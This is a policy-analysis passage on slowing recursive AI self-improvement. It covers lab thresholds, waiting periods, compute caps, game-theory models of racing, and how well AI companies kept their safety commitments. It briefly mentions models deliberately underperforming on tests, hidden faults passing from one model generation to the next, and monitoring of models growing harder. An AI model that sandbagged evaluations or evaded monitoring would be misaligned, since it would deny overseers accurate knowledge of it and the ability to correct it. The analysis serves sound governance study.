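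All three companies have at some point used a speed-up of research as a threshold, and METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard such a threshold can be to apply. The study estimated that research had sped up by a factor of 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible. That is precise enough to conclude that Anthropic was below a fivefold threshold, but not to determine whether it had crossed a twofold one.

The answer also depends on how much of the increase counts and on the baseline. Anthropic's research was going at twice the old rate if the whole increase counts, but about 1.8 times the old rate if only the roughly 80% that METR attributed to AI counts. OpenAI compares with 2024, whereas METR compared with a period that ran until October 2025.

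OpenAI's threshold also depends on what counts as "generational", which OpenAI decides. Its example implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by about two months. If that was a new generation, OpenAI was already moving about twice as fast as in 2024, but if it was an update, the gap doesn't count toward the threshold. OpenAI could therefore stay under the threshold by describing large improvements as updates.

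### The argument that OpenAI's line comes too late

The critical post mainly objects that the threshold takes effect too late. Suppose "several months" means six, and AI research jumps to five times its 2024 speed and stays there. By the time OpenAI has to stop, it has made thirty months of progress at the old rate, which the post rounds up to about three years. Its author expects the real figure to be worse, because research that had reached five times its old speed would probably go on to ten or twenty. The post argues that the other route to Critical, a model that outperforms the best human researchers, does not help much, because the threshold should have given warning before such a model existed.

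"Sustainably" could also be read more favourably, to mean that OpenAI should stop once it expects the pace to last, before the months have passed. OpenAI has also promised more than the threshold requires. It said in its September policy paper that it would slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and in August it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run after concerns about hacking ability. So OpenAI might well stop before reaching Critical, but no outsider could point to a sentence in the framework that requires it to.

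OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August. The rewrite will address the complaint about timing only if the new self-improvement threshold is lower or comes with earlier steps.

The post also objects that OpenAI certifies itself. According to the GPT-5.5 safety report, outside organisations tested the model for biological and hacking risks and for deliberately underperforming on tests, but self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator.

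The post proposes instead that developers halt when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon has reached two months. A good researcher working without AI takes roughly that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. This threshold is much more precise than OpenAI's wording, but METR's tasks were already close to their upper limit at 16 hours, so someone would first have to build and time a set of tasks that take skilled people two months. The gap between METR's benchmark and OpenAI's internal figures also suggests that a model could pass that test well before it could do two months of real research, or that a company could train models that were poor at the test but good at research.

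The choice of a distant line may be partly political. In the discussion under the post, one participant wanted an immediate pause but thought people would more readily accept a future red line than one that applied today.

### Scoring the model instead of the research

A capability threshold avoids the problem of measuring research speed, because an evaluator can test a finished model. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of such thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also proposed a limit, adjustable over time, on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Brockman favour measuring capability using perplexity, which they call their closest approximation of a model's IQ, together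 with other tests.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next words is one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and varies continuously, so a company can see that a model is approaching a limit long before the model reaches it.

A perplexity limit is a poor basis for a shared rule, however. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore keep its model's perplexity just above the limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress. OpenAI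 published its own scores but calculated them with internal code that outsiders can't check.

The proposal has one advantage over the Critical threshold, which is that a company would have to stop once it could no longer monitor its models, well before anyone had a superhuman researcher. OpenAI wants the criteria for crossing the first line to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, and it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. But Altman and Brockman did not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

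Much also depends on what a developer must do when it reaches the limit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now. Safeguards can slow a company indirectly. OpenAI's newer monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Writing the documentation may hardly slow a company, since AI can help. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company would find difficult to game.

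He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. OpenAI does the same. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators in California and the European Union, covers released models, but covers models in internal use only in some cases. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is partly "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Judgement can make a company more careful, and OpenAI says it has treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out. But relying on judgement also makes a breach almost impossible to prove, because a company that decides wrongly has still followed the procedure.

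### Telling routine work from self-improvement

A rule could limit the share of research that AI does without human review, instead of measuring models. It would have to distinguish the research it covers from everything else a company does with AI.

Amodei describes a spectrum with full recursive self-improvement at one end. At the other is work that companies have done for years, such as using models to make calculations run more efficiently on their chips and to write code that filters data. Each of these tasks is mundane, as he says, but a more efficient calculation speeds up every later training run, and thousands of such improvements could together produce most of the acceleration that a limit is meant to control.

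Krystal Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, covers how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations is promising because the same model can suggest a line of code to an engineer or run unattended for a week, training and testing new versions of itself. A rule could restrict the second use without affecting the first.

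The Institute for Security and Technology has not finished developing thresholds that people can act on. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* lists them as an aim of the project, along with ways to monitor systems that modify their own behaviour and to escalate concerns about them. The team sees broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like".

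Even with a settled definition, a company could meet a review requirement without slowing much, because it would calculate the share of work reviewed from its own logs and decide what counts as one piece of work. If an engineer approves a summary of a thousand experiments, the company could count that as a thousand pieces of reviewed work rather than one. It could also raise that share by adding trivial tasks that people check quickly.

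Amdahl's law implies that the time people spend on research limits how much AI can speed it up. Suppose human review takes 5% of the time the whole research process took before AI. Research can then go at most 20 times as fast. If reviewers hurry, or let another model do most of the reading, and review falls to 1% of the original total, the limit rises to 100 times, even though the company still reviews everything. A drafter could require a minimum number of review hours for each decision. That rule would be precise, but it would be rather wasteful and would not make anyone read carefully.

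### Limiting computing power

Computing power is easier to count. Companies already record which jobs run on which chips and for how long, and an auditor or a cloud provider could in principle compare those records with the capacity of a data centre. The difficulty is deciding which jobs to count.

A limit on automated research alone is the easiest to avoid. A company could log an experiment as human research if a person chose it from a list drawn up by an AI agent. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a cap on all computing power used for research and development, so that no one has to separate human research from automated research. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rises with use, and a separate cap on any single training run would guard against evasion. A company could still record research as customer service or product work. A cap that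 included those uses would be hard to evade, but it would also restrict the ordinary use of AI, which few people who want to slow frontier development want to do.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland prefers caps on research computing to rules that block a model when its safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. He thinks such rules can't avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist, Khan and colleagues would combine the two ideas. They would first specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI more widely. They are not sure that the benefits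 of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they want the preparation done in case pacing proves necessary.

It is uncertain how much a cap on computing power would slow progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of AI's time horizon. In that model, better algorithms come from running more experiments, which need more chips. The model assumes that AI cannot keep finding better methods without more computing power, an assumption the paper describes as contestable. A limit on self-improvement most needs to cover the case where this assumption is false. If AI researchers learned to get twice as much from each experiment, a company could double its progress with the same number of chips and still comply with the cap.

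### The waiting period

Amodei's essay of 30 November gives a number, which his September plan lacked. It proposes a fixed waiting period after training, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. He suggests that a law initially set the period at 60 to 90 days, and that a qualified agency be able to lengthen it substantially. The rule would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities".

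Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The article, a Reuters report, says the period is shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days because of pressure to balance safety with investors' demand for new models. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. The restriction covers only capabilities work, so researchers may use the new model for safety work from the first day.

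Amodei compares the waiting period to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others, and control rods absorb some of the neutrons to keep the reaction from running away. In AI research, each model helps build the next, and the waiting period delays every round.

Suppose a company needs *C* days to develop a model with the help of the previous one, must wait *W* days before using each new model, and does no work during the wait. It can then complete at most one generation every *C* + *W* days, or 365 / (*C* + *W*) generations a year.

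| Development cycle (illustrative) | Waiting period | Generations per year | Reduction, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | None | 4.1 | None |
| 90 days | 14 days | 3.5 | 13% |
| 90 days | 60 days | 2.4 | 40% |
| 90 days | 90 days | 2.0 | 50% |
| 14 days | None | 26.1 | None |
| 14 days | 14 days | 13.0 | 50% |

The comparison with a control rod works in one respect, because the rule has more effect as research accelerates. A 14-day wait would reduce the rate of a 90-day cycle by at most 13%, but it would halve the rate of a 14-day cycle. Even if AI cut development time almost to nothing, a company that obeyed the rule would get no more than about 26 generations a year. But it could make each generation a bigger improvement.

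In practice the reductions would be smaller than those in the table, because researchers can keep using older models during the wait. Suppose a new model lets them work 20% faster than its predecessor did. In a 14-day wait, they would do as much with the old model as they could in 11.7 days with the new one, so they would lose 2.3 days of progress. In a 60-day wait, they would lose 10. If the new model doubled their speed, the losses would be 7 and 30 days. Engineers can also spend the wait preparing data or starting the next training run, neither of which needs the newest model.

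*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Dewi Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are longer than a single wait because the losses accumulate over several generations. Both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped to gain from pacing as a whole.

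Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, found something similar. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to the rule throughout the period of rapid acceleration. These medians are very uncertain, and both analyses come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland still supports the idea and wants a longer wait.

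Delaying a training run may achieve even less. Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

The wait is also meant to give a company time to test a model before the model can influence its successors. For someone mainly worried about a hidden fault passing from one generation to the next, two weeks of good testing may matter more than two weeks of slower research.

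### How to wait without waiting

Counting days is simple, but a company could shorten the wait by choosing when to start the count. If the count began with an early version of the model, saved partway through training, a 14-day wait could be over before training had finished. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is another weak point, because a company that released many upgrades, each too small to count as significant, might never have to wait. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement.

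Careful drafting can close much of this gap. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one detailed rule. A developer would send an auditor a hash of each saved version of a model. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. For a fixed number of days afterward, the developer could use that exact version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults take longer to find, such as those that appear in groups of agents or over long tasks.

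annawang would compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small upgrades add up until the rule applies. Developers could keep training a model during the wait, because forbidding this would encourage them to save fewer versions for testing, and improved methods would pile up unused until training resumed. In an emergency, an auditor could release a single version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was exempt would face a penalty, which annawang leaves undecided.

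The exemption for safety work is harder to tighten. Under annawang's version, only testing could go ahead during the wait. Anthropic's commitment also allows safety research, much of which makes models more capable. For instance, a method that helps a weak model supervise a stronger one can make the stronger one more useful. A company could develop such a method with its new model on the second day of the wait and use it in the next training run. It could truthfully call the work safety research, even though the new model would already have improved its successor.

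## Why would a developer slow down if its rivals might not?

A developer that slows its research loses ground to any rival that doesn't. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies wrote in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

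Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each gains by cheating whatever the other does. If they play only once, both cheat. But AI companies face each other repeatedly, so a company that cheats now may lose its rival's cooperation later.

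### A repeated game between two developers

Suppose two developers agree to slow down. Each period, they receive the payoffs below, with the developer's own payoff first. The numbers are illustrative, and the thresholds depend on them.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer threatens to race forever if it discovers that the other has cheated. Whether the threat works depends on how long cheating stays secret and how much the developers care about the future. Let *k* be the number of periods before the rival finds out, and let *d* be the discount factor, which is how much a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth to a developer now.

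Keeping the agreement forever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which adds up to 3 / (1 − *d*). A cheat earns 5 for *k* periods and 1 in every period after that, which is worth

(5(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *d*ᵏ) / (1 − *d*).

Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*ᵏ, or

*d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5.

*d* must be at least 0.50 if the rival discovers cheating after one period, and at least 0.71 if discovery takes two.

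A company with ordinary commercial impatience would still keep this agreement. If each period in the model lasts a year, and the company values next year's profits at 87% of this year's, it would comply even if cheating took four years to discover. The agreement would be less robust without the model's assumption that a company that cheats loses its advantage once its rival starts racing again.

### When a secret lead outlasts its discovery

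RSI weakens that assumption, because a secret lead may keep growing until the rival discovers it, and by then the rival may be unable to catch up. Suppose the cheat earns *L* in each period after discovery, instead of 1. The condition becomes

*d*ᵏ ≥ 2 / (5 − *L*).

| Periods before discovery | Minimum *d* if *L* = 1 | Minimum *d* if *L* = 2 | Minimum *d* if *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | None is enough |
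| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | None is enough |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | None is enough |

When *L* reaches 3, a developer that cheats earns as much after discovery as it would have by keeping the agreement, so the threat no longer deters it, however patient it is. Early detection therefore matters more under recursive self-improvement, because it gives a secret lead less time to grow.

A company may also think that the game will end soon. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a game played only once. The formula multiplies *d* by the chance that the game continues. If a company has a *d* of 0.9 but sees a 30% chance that each period will be the last, its effective discount factor is 0.63. That is enough if discovery takes one period but not if it takes two.

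Leads do not seem to have compounded this way so far. Amodei wrote in November that US frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Askell and colleagues also point out that AI may be a race with no finish line, and that late entrants to a market often benefit from the leader's research. But companies' fear of a rival gaining a decisive lead can undermine an agreement even if no such lead is possible.

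### A race that one team wins

The best-known model of an AI race assumes the first team to finish wins everything. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), each of *n* teams has a skill level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

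Teams also differ from one model run to another in enmity, *e*. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If skill varies between 0 and μ, and no team knows how skilled anyone is, each team chooses

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

When μ = 1, a team that abandons all precautions gains an advantage equal to the difference between the least and most skilled teams. Two teams with maximum enmity take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

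The model gives some support to measures that make a rival's victory easier to accept. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, cite the promise as a response to race dynamics.

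Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams in the example know each other's skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result. Information can raise or lower the risk, because teams compete more when they learn they are close and less when they learn they are far apart. Under a pacing standard, this is a reason to publish whether a company has complied but not how capable its unreleased models are.

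*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a later, more pessimistic model, in which players race however large the potential catastrophe. Because the catastrophe would hurt everyone no matter who caused it, it cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting a rival move first. But its size matters again if one player's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes roughly this view, arguing that racing is not in the racer's own interest because it makes opponents more likely to race and its benefits are probably overestimated.

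### If each company would rather slow down

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too. Suppose a developer is worried enough about dangerous AI that a secret lead is worth only 2 to it, instead of 5. If its rival holds back, the developer now does best by holding back too, for a payoff of 3.

The developer still has to trust its rival. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3*p* from slowing down and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it slows down when *p* is at least 0.5. If the payoff from being left behind is −2 instead of 0, *p* must be at least 0.75. In a single round of the original game, by contrast, trust is not enough, because the developer gets a higher payoff from racing even if it is certain that its rival will slow down.

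Askell and colleagues make the same comparison in general terms. They find that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, when mutual restraint is more valuable, when mutual racing is more harmful, and when each would lose less by holding back alone or gain less by cheating. Repetition can also give a prisoner's dilemma payoffs more like those of a stag hunt (an assurance game), because fear of retaliation makes cheating less attractive. Reliable information about one another's conduct might be enough to slow companies down in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need a penalty for cheating.

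Many of the companies' statements fit the assurance game, including Altman's statement in July that pacing AI as models become more capable was "in everyone's interest" and Anthropic's call in June for a joint, verifiable slowdown. However, a company in a prisoner's dilemma also has reason to say such things, because it benefits when its rivals slow down.

Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence, since false statements to investors carry legal risk. In it, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A developer that holds back while others race faces this disadvantage in both games. Anthropic's remark in June about the temptation to continue secretly during a pause fits the prisoner's dilemma more closely.

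Companies have also held back without any assurance from rivals. Neither game predicts this if the companies expect those rivals to race. In September OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it performed worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements slow its releases. But Altman described the Astra decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A company that withholds a bad product may be acting in its own commercial interest.

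In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back new versions of its strongest models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company had promised to wait, so neither broke its word, but there was no visible mutual restraint that could have built trust.

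Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks the companies do not need such an exchange. He argues that each company has enough reason to be careful on its own, because users will avoid agents that don't follow their instructions and companies face significant liability for harm. In a post quoted in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), he wrote that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without asking anyone else to wait.

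Askell and colleagues agree that markets and liability encourage safety, and think these forces help explain why drug companies do not generally race to the bottom. They expect these forces to work less well for AI because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company could pay. Liability can also come late. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children (Thomas 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*).

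Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants in a two-player game simulating such a race. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but raised that player's risk of a setback at the end. Increasing the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often participants made unsafe moves.

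The rival's behaviour had a clearer effect. In the fullest version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was significant in only some versions. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and each player risked only their own payoff, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Still, the effect of a rival's move suggests that early, visible restraint by one company could influence the others.

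### Clauses that let a company match its rivals

The "marginal risk" section of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability in the same area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

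The provision drew criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* treats it as an escape hatch. Restraint can reasonably be conditional, since in the repeated game the threat to resume racing keeps both companies to the agreement. But OpenAI's clause is a weak threat because any developer can trigger it, including one that never agreed to hold back and does not care how OpenAI responds.

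The conditions also become easier to meet as the rival behaves worse. A reckless release raises the existing risk, so OpenAI's own contribution looks smaller, and OpenAI needs few safeguards to be more protective than a company with none. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer.

The clause also covers self-improvement. If a rival reached the Critical level without adequate safeguards, OpenAI would apparently still have to halt at that level, but it could settle for weaker safeguards and resume sooner. OpenAI must announce such a change, which acts as a check. However, its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce this separately. A rival's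 behaviour can therefore influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

Anthropic has made a broader change for similar reasons. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer). The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

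OpenAI can use its clause only after confirming that a particular rival has acted, whereas Anthropic removed its promise because of how it expected competitors in general to behave. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts Anthropic's reasoning and finds that more worrying, because a sound argument was enough to remove the promise once it became a competitive disadvantage.

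### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies more careful. In what he calls a race to the top, a leading company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to adopt similar practices. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

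In the game, this raises the payoff from holding back, because a careful company gains staff and customers. For example, OpenAI followed Anthropic's lead on embedded evaluators without any agreement between the two companies. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz, the companies have given evaluators less access than an employee would have, partly to protect intellectual property. A competitor can copy the visible part of a practice and leave out some of the more burdensome part.

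Recruits and customers would find it harder to reward a company for slowing down than for publishing risk reports, because they can find out whether it publishes the reports but not whether its researchers waited 14 days before using a new model. Slowing down may also leave the company with a worse product, which would drive those recruits and customers away.

Amodei also admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but accelerates the field by staying ahead. This is Mowshowitz's main objection. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, which induces others to enter both races, and he considers even Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate. He also points out that a company could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, but less powerfully. The approach therefore reduces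 risk only if the safety practices that competitors copy lower it by more than Anthropic's acceleration of the field raises it, and Anthropic's success in spreading evaluators is not enough to show that.

### Companies that do not join

An agreement between two developers is less stable if a third company keeps racing. Suppose the outsider takes enough business from the other two to reduce each one's payoff from mutual restraint from 3 per period to 2, while their other payoffs stay the same. The agreement can then last only if *d*ᵏ is at least 0.75. If the payoff from mutual restraint falls to 1, the two developers do no better by cooperating than by racing, and no threat can sustain the agreement.

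Meta is the most prominent company to have rejected coordination. Zuckerberg says Meta has committed a "significant majority" of its computing power to products instead of self-improving AI, and that other laboratories could do the same. If Meta has done this, it may threaten a slowdown less than its refusal suggests. But the remaining computing power could still support a large research programme, and outsiders have no agreed way to check how Meta divides it between the two uses.

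Musk endorsed Amodei's call but did not expect research to slow. Nvidia has less reason to want a slowdown because it sells chips to competing AI developers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Competition from Chinese developers limits how long an American slowdown could last. Amodei estimates that the US lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, and he hopes that pacing will gain an extra year or two. If Chinese companies continued at their present speed, a slowdown of that length would use up the entire lead. This is close to a worst case, because Chinese progress may also slow if it depends on learning from American models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury's position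 is that America can't pause because China won't.

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer cannot make others wait before using it for research. A standard could require the developer to wait before publishing, but only if the developer had joined.

Even a company that supports pacing can benefit when a rival slows down. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September essay. While Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker reports Google's claim that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents.

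The last of these releases came before Amodei's November essay, so none of them was a response to it, and Google had not promised to wait. Google may have slowed research that outsiders cannot see. But in September Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", and nothing Google has signed requires it to slow down when it sees such signs.

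## Have AI developers kept their earlier safety promises?

AI developers have kept many of their promises to test their models and publish information about them. Their record on promises to stop is worse, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened theirs or made them depend on what competitors do. But in 2026, both companies held back valuable work though no law or agreement required it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

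In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report what their models can and cannot do. None of the commitments limited the pace of development.

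*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their text. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

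The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple scored lowest (13.3%). The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments suited the first group's business practices better. If so, a high score may partly show that a company had promised what it was already doing.

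Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92.2%, but many earned those points automatically because they made no models that generate audio or images. The eight that made such models averaged 83.9%. Companies averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams, by building safety assessments into the steps before a launch and giving the teams tools to block malicious users.

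Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 getting zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.

These percentages reflect what companies made public, so they don't show how many promises were kept. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero on that commitment, although only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information. The researchers were also sometimes generous. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

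The two scorers used the same indicators but disagreed about a quarter of the cases. Wang and colleagues attribute many of these disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments. A company accused of breaking such a promise therefore has plenty of room to argue.

### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised that, in extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. These promises went further than either joint text that companies signed in 2026, though each company set its own thresholds.

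*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had failed to publish a framework. Publishing a document was probably the easiest part of the pledge, since it did not require a company to give up any research or sales.

OpenAI reported its own progress on the Seoul pledges in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that customers, governments and other outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. At that time, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews. Anthropic's current policy provides for an outside review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether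 the results were safe.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on a broader set of practices. In the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety.

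The grades mostly measure whether a company's practices are good enough, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still fail. But the reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute is not neutral, since it later published a statement condemning Anthropic for a reckless race to recursive self-improvement. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents largely support what the reviewers said about them.

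### How Anthropic changed its policy

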